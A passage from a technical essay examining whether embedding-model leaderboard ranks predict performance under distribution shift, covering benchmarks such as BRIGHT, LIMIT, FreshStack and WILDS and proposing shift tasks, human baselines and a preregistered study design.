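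Repeated testing adds to the problem. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites BEIR as an example of a benchmark that systems overfit through constant use on leaderboards. In 2021, a BEIR score mostly measured transfer from MS MARCO to unfamiliar data, but a recent encoder's score also reflects familiarity with the data, to a degree that differs between models.

### Queries that need reasoning

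*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) has 1,384 queries in twelve datasets, and a relevant document need not resemble the query in words or topic. Seven datasets use posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In these, a passage is relevant if an accepted or popular answer cites its web page and three annotators agree that it helps. Annotators also added unhelpful pages on the same topic to make the search hard. The other five datasets cover coding and mathematics. For a programming exercise, for example, the relevant documents are solved exercises that need the same algorithm, even if one exercise is about trains and the other about warehouses.

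SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which then led MTEB's retrieval ranking, scored 59.0 on BEIR and 18.3 on BRIGHT. The drop alone doesn't show that the ranking changed, because all 13 systems scored low on BRIGHT. The highest score was 22.5, by gte-Qwen1.5-7B, although the text of the BRIGHT paper gives the maximum as 24.3. SFR fell from first to fifth, but if the other twelve systems had kept their order, Spearman's rho between the two rankings would still be 0.95.

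Four of the encoders have overall MTEB averages on the same 56 English datasets, so their order can be compared:

| Encoder | MTEB average | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 67.6 | 18.3 |
| E5-Mistral | 66.6 | 17.9 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.2 | 13.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 14.9 |

Only the bottom two models swap places, which gives a rho of 0.8. That probably overstates the agreement across all 13 models, because the table omits the four that overtook SFR. One of these was Instructor-XL, a 2022 encoder about a fifth of SFR's size.

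Model rankings also differ within BRIGHT. The rankings by average score on its seven StackExchange datasets and on its five coding and mathematics datasets correlate with a rho of only 0.43. Instructor-XL ranks first on the StackExchange datasets and ninth on the others, while E5-Mistral ranks ninth on the StackExchange datasets and third on the others. No outside leaderboard could closely match both rankings, so "queries that need reasoning" is too broad a category to have one ranking.

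The ranking changes again if a language model first reasons about the query and the system searches with that reasoning. This raised average scores by up to 12.2 points. BM25 gained the most, moving from 11th of 13 with the original queries to first with GPT-4's reasoning. Su and colleagues suggest this is because BM25 can take any text as a query, while machine-written reasoning is out-of-distribution for trained encoders. A developer who plans to rewrite queries should compare encoders on the rewritten ones.

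The 2024 scores don't show what retrievers can do now. By June 2025, *TongSearch-QR* (2025) could include ReasonIR, a retriever trained specifically for such queries, in its comparison. BRIGHT was still in use in September 2026, when *QReason* (2026) described it as challenging and used it to test a method for reordering search results. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) builds an extended benchmark from only the StackExchange part, arguing that the coding and theorem parts depend too heavily on specialist syntax and formal logic to test general reasoning. Readers of a current BRIGHT ranking need to check whether it compares plain encoders, encoders trained for this kind of query, or whole systems with rewriting and reordering.

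### Sets of documents that embeddings struggle to return

A query can be simple and still cause trouble if it calls for an unusual combination of documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that the length of an embedding limits how many combinations a search can return. Take n documents, and suppose that for every possible group of k documents there is a query that places the whole group above all the others. Let all embeddings have length 1, and let the similarity of the lowest-scoring document in the group exceed that of the best outsider by at least 2γ. The argument then has three steps:

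1. Two queries that return different groups must lie at least 2γ apart, because each ranks some document clearly above one that the other query prefers.
2. Balls of radius γ around all these queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
3. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ small ones.

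There are C(n, k) possible groups, which means that

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ).

With γ = 0.1, an embedding needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return every possible pair from a million documents, far fewer than common embeddings have. Returning every possible group of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. With ten million documents, the minimum for groups of 1,000 rises to 4,257, more than the 4,096 dimensions of the largest common embeddings. However, these minimums apply to returning all possible groups, and users ask for only some of them.

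In a second experiment, Weller and colleagues estimated the practical limit. They dropped the language model and adjusted the query and document embeddings directly to try to get every pair right. For each small dimension d, they recorded the number of documents at which this first failed, then fitted a curve and extended it. The curve gives a limit of about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions and 4 million for 1,024, though these values lie far outside the range they tested.

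LIMIT is a dataset of 50,000 invented people, each with a list of things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, such as apples, and exactly two people do. The correct answers all come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. In other search collections, a document rarely shares queries with many other relevant documents.

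The encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents among the first 100 results. On a version with only the 46 people, E5-Mistral found 29.5% of the correct documents in its first two results, while BM25 found 97.8%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all the documents and queries at once, answered every query correctly.

The dimension bound can't explain this on its own, because directly adjusted embeddings solve the small version with 12 dimensions and E5-Mistral has 4,096. Scores rise with embedding length, but the encoders evidently use their dimensions poorly for this task. To check whether the texts were merely unfamiliar, Weller and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on about 2,000 similar examples with different things to like. The share of correct documents in its first ten results rose from almost zero to at most 2.8%. Training it on the test queries themselves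 raised that share to almost 100%. They conclude that domain shift is not the cause. They tried only one encoder and a small training set, though, so longer or more varied training might still help.

BM25 loses its advantage when the wording changes. When Gemini replaced the words for the things people like with synonyms in the small version's documents, BM25 lost more than 89% of its score and fell below most of the encoders, while Qwen3-Embedding lost 38.9%.

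Weller and colleagues plot LIMIT scores against BEIR scores and see no obvious correlation, but they tested only six embedding models, too few to rule out a fairly strong one. They also note that smaller models such as Arctic Embed do worse on both, which hints at some relation. LIMIT shows that highly ranked encoders can still fail at this kind of search, but it provides little evidence on whether they fail less than lower-ranked ones.

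### New topics and later years

FreshStack uses questions about recent software, which older training data can't cover well. The questions and answers come from posts on the programming site Stack Overflow between January 2023 and June 2024. They cover five topics, including LangChain, a toolkit for language-model applications. The documents are pieces of code and documentation from public repositories. GPT-4o splits each answer into essential facts and judges which documents support them. When an expert checked 60 of the matches, 72% were right, 12% partly right and 17% wrong.

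The score, α-nDCG@10, rewards results that cover different facts. On this measure, the order of four retrievers varies with the topic (scores times 100):

| Retriever | LangChain | Yolo | Laravel | Angular | Godot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.0 | 13.7 | 31.9 | 25.9 | 14.4 |
| BGE (Gemma-2) | 21.6 | 25.8 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 19.9 |
| E5-Mistral | 30.4 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 21.7 |
| voyage-large-2 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 28.2 |

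Three of the four retrievers lead on at least one topic, and E5-Mistral ranks first on LangChain but last on Laravel, a toolkit for web servers. The mean rank correlation between two topics is 0.28. This is a rough estimate from four retrievers and as few as 57 questions per topic, but rankings on one software topic may be a poor guide to rankings on another. A combination of all four retrievers beat each of them on every topic except Godot, so combining retrievers can be safer than choosing one by its rank.

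These results don't isolate the effect of time, because FreshStack has no matching set of older questions on the same topics. Its questions have also aged, so the benchmark stays current only if someone keeps rebuilding it, as Thakur and colleagues intend.

LongEval, a shared test for search systems, addresses time more directly by evaluating systems as a collection changes. Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, describe its third edition, in which 19 teams took part in web search and the search of scientific articles. They measured nDCG and changes in each system's effectiveness. *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) treats the problem as one of replication and examines whether five systems' LongEval results hold at later dates. If researchers tested encoders from all parts of the MTEB leaderboard this way,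 they could measure both how the encoders rank and how much their effectiveness drops over time.

### A shift or a new task?

Whether these results count against a leaderboard depends partly on what one calls a shift. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes unfamiliar types of query from unfamiliar collections, and tests the first by dividing MS MARCO into five query types. Under both kinds of shift, a relevant document is still one that meets the need behind the query in the usual way. BRIGHT's programming exercises define relevance differently. An annotator following MS MARCO's guidelines would mark different documents as relevant, so the task itself is new in these datasets.

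BEIR's three question-answering datasets use roughly the same rule for relevance as MS MARCO. Across the ten systems, the rank correlation between MS MARCO scores and average scores on these datasets is 0.80. The correlation is 0.10 for BEIR's two argument datasets, where the user wants arguments about a claim or, in one dataset, arguments against it. The approximate 95% intervals, 0.3 to 0.95 and −0.6 to 0.7, overlap, so these results support the idea that changing the rule matters but don't prove it.

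A new rule for which documents count as relevant doesn't always reorder models, though. Two of BRIGHT's datasets share queries about mathematics and science. In the first, which has 194 queries, the system must find solved problems that use the same theorem. In the second, which keeps 76 of those queries, it must find the statement of the theorem. Across the 13 systems, rho between scores on the two datasets is 0.90. But the scores themselves change very unevenly. Voyage's encoder scores 27.4 on the first and 11.6 on the second, while gte-Qwen1.5-7B goes from 27.8 to 32.9. Some common ability, perhaps knowledge of mathematics, seems to help on both datasets.

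If BRIGHT is a distribution shift, SFR lost 41 points under it, and its leaderboard score greatly overstated its reliability. If BRIGHT is a new task, there is no drop to measure, but the leaderboard doesn't cover such queries and a user who has them needs a different test. The second reading fits the coding and theorem datasets better. It is less clear for the forum posts, because a page that helps to answer a question is close to what ordinary search users want. Su and colleagues trained GritLM further on StackExchange posts, answers and documents from the benchmark, but its average on the forum datasets stayed at about 20, which suggests that unfamiliar subjects are not the main difficulty there.

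LIMIT tests how many combinations of documents an encoder can distinguish. It uses the ordinary rule for relevance, that the relevant document states the answer, but training on similar data hardly improved results. A leaderboard whose queries use few combinations of documents can't measure this ability, however many subjects and languages it covers.

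## What benchmark designers could add

Benchmark designers could add shift tasks, which train a classifier on data from one source and test it on data from another. These tasks would routinely measure how much performance a model loses under a shift. Specialist and private benchmarks can't measure that loss, and the census study measured it for only four encoders. Researchers have also proposed or tried other additions, such as machine-written variants of test items, private datasets and human baselines.

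### A shift task, step by step

A shift task needs two collections of text with the same set of labels, such as reviews of kitchen goods and reviews of films, each marked positive or negative. One collection is the source and the other is the target. The test could run as follows:

1. The designer splits each collection into training texts and test texts, with equally many training texts in both, say 5,000.
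2. The encoder embeds all the texts and stays frozen throughout.
3. A logistic regression learns from the source training texts. Cross-validation on those texts determines how closely it may fit them, separately for each encoder.
4. This classifier labels the source test texts, which gives the ordinary score, and the target test texts, which gives the shifted score.
5. A second logistic regression learns from the target training texts and labels the target test texts. Its score is the ceiling.
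6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 with other random draws of training texts and counts how often each classifier predicts each label.

Tuning each encoder's classifier separately avoids a weakness of the census study, which used settings that suited one of its four encoders. The counts in step 6 show whether a classifier gives every text the same label.

The designer can then report the shifted score, the drop and the effective robustness. The last of these needs a baseline, so the designer also has to choose a reference group of encoders, fit a line to their scores and publish it. In the invented example below, the line through the reference group is

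expected shifted score = 1.5 × ordinary score − 55.

| Encoder (invented scores) | Ordinary score | Ceiling | Shifted score | Drop | Effective robustness | Ceiling minus shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 83 | 77 | 13 | −3 | 6 |
| B | 84 | 82 | 74 | 10 | +3 | 8 |
| C | 76 | 69 | 64 | 12 | +5 | 5 |
| Order, best first | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, B, A | C, A, B |

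The encoders rank in a different order in each of the last four columns. A user who has labels only from the source should choose A, because it labels the most target texts correctly. C has the highest effective robustness but scores 13 points lower than A on the target.

If 60% of the target texts are positive, a fourth encoder whose classifier labeled every text "positive" would score 60, only 4 points below C. The designer should therefore publish the counts from step 6 beside the scores.

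### What the ceiling separates

The ceiling splits the drop into two parts:

drop = (ordinary score − ceiling) + (ceiling − shifted score).

The first part measures how much harder the target is, even for a classifier trained on it. The second part measures transfer failure, the loss from training on the source instead. A's drop of 13 points consists of 7 for difficulty and 6 for transfer, while B's drop of 10 consists of 2 for difficulty and 8 for transfer. B therefore has the smallest drop but transfers worst. A user who can label 5,000 target texts would find B almost as good as A (82 compared with 83).

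Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue for this kind of comparison in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts. In one case, they trained models to predict whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, as it might under a distribution shift. But training models specifically on the groups or places with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so the shift was not the cause. The researchers suspect that the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

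A fair ceiling needs as many labelled training texts from the target as from the source. In WILDS, the source training sets contain most of the data, so Koh and colleagues never used a ceiling trained only on the target. For four datasets, they trained on a mixture of source and target data and tested on the target. This needs fewer target labels but can understate the ceiling, because one model has to fit both distributions. Matching the set sizes is easier in a benchmark of frozen encoders, which trains only a small classifier. A few thousand target texts may be enough, and the designer can cut the source training set to the same size.

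A gap between the ceiling and the shifted score doesn't show that the encoder is to blame, because a Y|X shift can cause one with any encoder. The classifier trained on the target also learns how common each label is there. For example, low earners are much more common in the Puerto Rican census data than in the Californian data, so some of the gap would reflect that difference alone. Reporting macro F1 beside accuracy helps to reveal such cases.

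Retrieval has no classifier to fit, but a designer could build a similar test in which the program chooses the best of several instructions on one collection and uses it on another. The ceiling would be the score with the instruction that works best on held-out queries from the second collection.

### Datasets with natural shifts

Three existing datasets show what a designer could use, and what can go wrong.

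The Amazon dataset in WILDS asks a model to predict a review's star rating, from one to five, for reviewers who do not appear in the training data. A fine-tuned language model averaged 71.9% accuracy, but only 53.8% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Koh and colleagues found similar differences among reviewers the model had seen in training, so unfamiliar reviewers explain little of this gap. Some of the gap is due to chance, since a model with a true accuracy of 72% on every reviewer would still score about 65% at the tenth percentile if each reviewer had written 75 reviews. A task based on this dataset would mostly test whether an encoder works for unusual writers. It could not have a ceiling for each reviewer, because few people write enough reviews to train a classifier.

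CivilComments consists of 448,000 comments on online articles, labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic groups. Classifiers often learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The model in WILDS had an average accuracy of 92.2%, but its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers all comments, most of which are harmless, while the second is the lowest accuracy on either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention any one group. Worst-group accuracy also varied far more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points compared with 0.1 for the average, so benchmark designers would have to average several runs before ranking encoders by it.

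The census dataset ACS Income offers the most shifts, because any state can be the source and any other state the target. But its templated sentences are unlike most text that people give to an encoder.

A benchmark meant to test the value of a leaderboard rank should also include shifts that cause only modest losses, or it will exaggerate how much encoders usually lose. Koh and colleagues included only shifts that caused a large loss, because they wanted to help others develop remedies. They tried several other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews, such as those to later years, and many caused only modest losses. Benchmarks should also combine shifts. In a WILDS dataset of satellite images, accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the test images also came from later years than the training images.

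MTEB could include all of this without a new framework. MTEB's *Tasks* defines a task as a dataset implementation plus the specifications for running a model on it and evaluating the output. MTEB's *Classification* lists 472 classification tasks, several based on Amazon reviews. The standard entry gives a task's languages, subject area, score and source of labels. It has no field for a separate target dataset, so readers can't tell from it whether the training and test texts differ in origin.

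The easiest distribution-shift tasks to add would pair datasets that MTEB already has. Its Amazon Polarity and IMDb tasks both involve classifying reviews as positive or negative, so a classifier trained on one could be tested on the other. Once an encoder has embedded both datasets, the extra work is fitting and scoring a few small classifiers.

Mattioli and colleagues say in *Data Curation Matters* that their census test could become a benchmark task for embeddings. MTEB's maintainers, Chung and colleagues, instead use the zero-shot score to address out-of-distribution generalization.

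### Other additions

Shift tasks don't reveal whether a public score is inflated or whether a lead is just noise. The table compares six further additions.

| Addition | What it would detect | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine rewriting at test time | Dependence on the exact wording of known test items | A language model has to rewrite each dataset, preferably several times | Rewriting can change the correct label or favour encoders trained on machine-written text |
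| Private datasets | Scores inflated by fitting the public data | New data, and staff to run every model | Some developers may have access, or the private data may differ in difficulty or language |
| Several prompts per task | A rank that depends on one favourable instruction | One more run for each prompt | Unsuitable prompts penalize a model that works well as documented |
| Intervals on ranks | Leads too small to be meaningful | Almost nothing | The intervals cover only data like the board's own |
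| Robustness profiles | A weakness that the average hides | Several datasets for each kind of shift | Readers may mistake a small drop for a good model |
| Human baselines | Tasks with ambiguous or faulty labels | Annotators for every language | A few people and a few dozen items give only a rough estimate |

Intervals are the easiest to recommend, because they require only scores that the leaderboard already has. Testing several prompts also adds little computation in retrieval if the instruction precedes only the queries, because the encoder then embeds the documents only once. In classification, the instruction precedes every text, so testing five prompts takes five times as much computation as testing one.

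Rewriting costs much more, because *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* needs 24 new versions of each dataset (eight kinds of rewriting with three random seeds each), and the language model that writes them is often far slower than an encoder. Its researchers therefore recommend using only paraphrases plus either expansion or summarization in practice, with translation added where users write in several languages. Checking the quality of single texts is cheap by comparison. The researchers estimated 30 seconds per rating and paid at least $24 an hour, so three ratings for each of 800 texts would take 20 hours and cost about $500. But they found signs that some crowd workers had used a language model to rate the texts. A benchmark could save money by rewriting the items once and publishing them, though developers could then tune their models to the published versions.

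HTEB also provides some evidence that a robustness profile doesn't depend only on the choice of datasets. When the researchers randomly split the datasets in half, the two halves ranked the models similarly for each type of rewriting, with median correlations between 0.80 and 0.96. Some of that agreement may be due to the models' general quality, because strong encoders tend to score well on every type of rewriting. A profile should therefore show the shifted scores first and the drops second.

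### What human baselines can add

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 13 encoders on the same samples from 16 MTEB datasets, covering 26 combinations of task and language. People averaged 77.6, behind three encoders, the best of which scored 80.1. People did better than the best encoder in only about 15% of the combinations, so a human score is not a ceiling in the sense used above.

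Its main use is to find bad labels. In one task, annotators had to assign an emotion to each short text, and two people chose the same label for only 52.1% of the texts. Fleiss' kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ was 0.39, which implies a chance agreement of about 21%. Human annotators matched the dataset's labels for 45.8% of texts, far fewer than the best encoder did. El Assadi and colleagues conclude that encoders get such scores by reproducing arbitrary labelling patterns. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because MTEB fits a classifier to labelled examples from the dataset, whereas the annotators had only instructions.

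A classifier that has learned one group of annotators' habits should lose that advantage on texts labelled by another group. To test this, researchers would need human scores on both the source and target datasets of a distribution shift, but HUME has them only for the original datasets. If people lost as many points as the encoders did, unclear labels in the target dataset would be a likely cause.

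El Assadi and colleagues suggest improving or removing a dataset if κ is below 0.4 or if the rank correlation between annotators is below 0.6. Their samples are too small to apply these limits strictly. Each task has 20 to 50 items, and with 48 texts, a human accuracy of 45.8% has a 95% interval from about 33% to 60%. Most non-English tasks had a single annotator, so agreement could not be measured. One of these was Arabic sentence similarity, the most striking result in favour of people, where the human score was 67.5 and the best encoder reached 40.9. The annotators also co-wrote the paper and had experience in language technology, so other people might do worse or better.

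Language models can't yet replace the annotators. El Assadi and colleagues tested nine language models on 19 of the combinations, and the best averaged 76.1, compared with 81.2 for people. In reranking, where people agree well with one another, the best language model scored 78.0 and people scored 88.3. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but benchmark designers would need to check the models' labels against people's before relying on them.

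### Objections

Developers would train on published shift tasks, just as they did with BEIR. If a developer trained an encoder on census sentences from every state, the test would no longer involve a shift for that encoder. Benchmark designers can slow this down by changing the target data, which is fairly easy with the census because there are thousands of pairs of states and the survey appears every year. Such changes make old and new scores harder to compare, but MTEB already records the task and dataset versions with each result, as Chung and colleagues describe. Some updates don't affect comparability. Version 2.0 of WILDS, for example, added unlabelled data to eight datasets and left the labelled data and the scoring unchanged. Developers should also declare whether they trained on the target data, and the leaderboard could show this beside the score, as MTEB does with its zero-shot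 score.

It is also true that no set of shifts covers every use. A benchmark can at least measure how much this matters, by checking whether its own shifts rank the models alike. Let r be the average correlation between the models' scores under two different shifts. If a new shift resembles those on the board about as much as they resemble one another, the average over k shifts has an expected correlation with it of

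r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, ten shifts give 0.67, and no number of shifts can give more than √r, or 0.71. With r = 0.2, ten shifts give 0.38 and the limit is 0.45. When r is that low, adding shifts would help users little, and they would do better to test a few encoders on their own data. Users whose data differ in a way the board doesn't cover can't rely on these figures.

The objection to private datasets is harder to answer. Outsiders can't reproduce the scores, and the dispute over RTEB shows how quickly developers lose trust when they suspect that a competitor has seen the data. Organizers could partly address this by keeping each dataset private for a fixed period, such as a year, and then publishing it with every model's output. If they also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the files at the start, anyone could later confirm that the files hadn't changed. Outsiders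 could then check the scores a year late, but the data could still leak in the meantime, and the organizers would have to pay for new data every year. MTEB's software can already exclude private tasks, so users could still run the rest of a benchmark themselves.

More columns would make the board harder to use, and some could lead developers to choose a worse model. In the invented table above, a developer who sorted by drop would choose B, and one who sorted by effective robustness would choose C, although A does best on the target. The default view should therefore show one average and its interval, and let users add the shifted score for the kind of change they expect. Drops, ceilings and effective robustness matter mainly to researchers, who can download them.

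### A minimum design for a decisive study

A single study could test whether leaderboard rank predicts robustness without rebuilding the leaderboard, if it avoided the problems that have left earlier results open to several interpretations.

The study would need about 40 encoders, spread evenly from the top of the board to the bottom, with at most two from any family. If the observed rank correlation were 0.7, the 95% interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.83, which would rule out both no relation and near-perfect agreement. Forty encoders are too few to rank the leaders reliably, so the study should also report how many points a user would lose by choosing the top-ranked encoder instead of the one that does best on the target.

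The study should include at least five examples of each kind of shift (e.g. place, time, author, subject and language). With only one or two, nobody could tell whether leaderboard rank fails to predict robustness to language shifts in general or only on one odd dataset. Each shift needs its own ordinary score and ceiling.

Every encoder must have results on every task, in the study and on the leaderboard that supplies the ranks. Otherwise missing results can distort the ranks, as may have happened to Zeta. The researchers should run all the models themselves and first reproduce a published score for each. Chung and colleagues found that encoders differ in which prefixes they use, whether the instruction also goes before the documents, and whether they scale their embeddings to length 1. In MTEB's own runs, the BGE models scored well below their reported results until the maintainers added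 support for prefixes.

Before seeing any results, the researchers should publish their plan. It should name the board, its date and the type of rank (Borda count or mean), the main score, and the rule for excluding collapsed classifiers. The plan should also specify three correlations:

- between leaderboard rank and the ordinary score on the study's tasks;
- between leaderboard rank and the shifted score;
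- between leaderboard rank and the failure to transfer, which is the ceiling minus the shifted score.

The first is a control. If it is as low as the second, the leaderboard predicts performance on these tasks poorly even without a shift, as the census study found for its four encoders. If the first is high and the second is low, the shift has changed the encoders' order. The third shows whether higher-ranked encoders lose less performance under the shift.

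The researchers should also state in advance which results would count as a success or a failure. For example, rank could count as a useful predictor if the whole interval for the second correlation is above 0.4, and as a poor one if it is all below 0.4. They should calculate the intervals by resampling whole families of encoders and whole shifts instead of single scores. If they also want to relate the ordinary score to the drop, they should calculate the score on one half of the source test texts and the drop on the other, so that an ordinary score that is high by chance doesn't also make the drop look larger.

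The computation would be modest. With 5,000 training and 5,000 test texts on each side of a shift, 25 shifts would contain 500,000 texts, and 40 encoders would produce 20 million embeddings. That is about as many as two or three encoders produce when embedding the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Most of the work would be finding 25 pairs of datasets whose labels mean the same thing in both.
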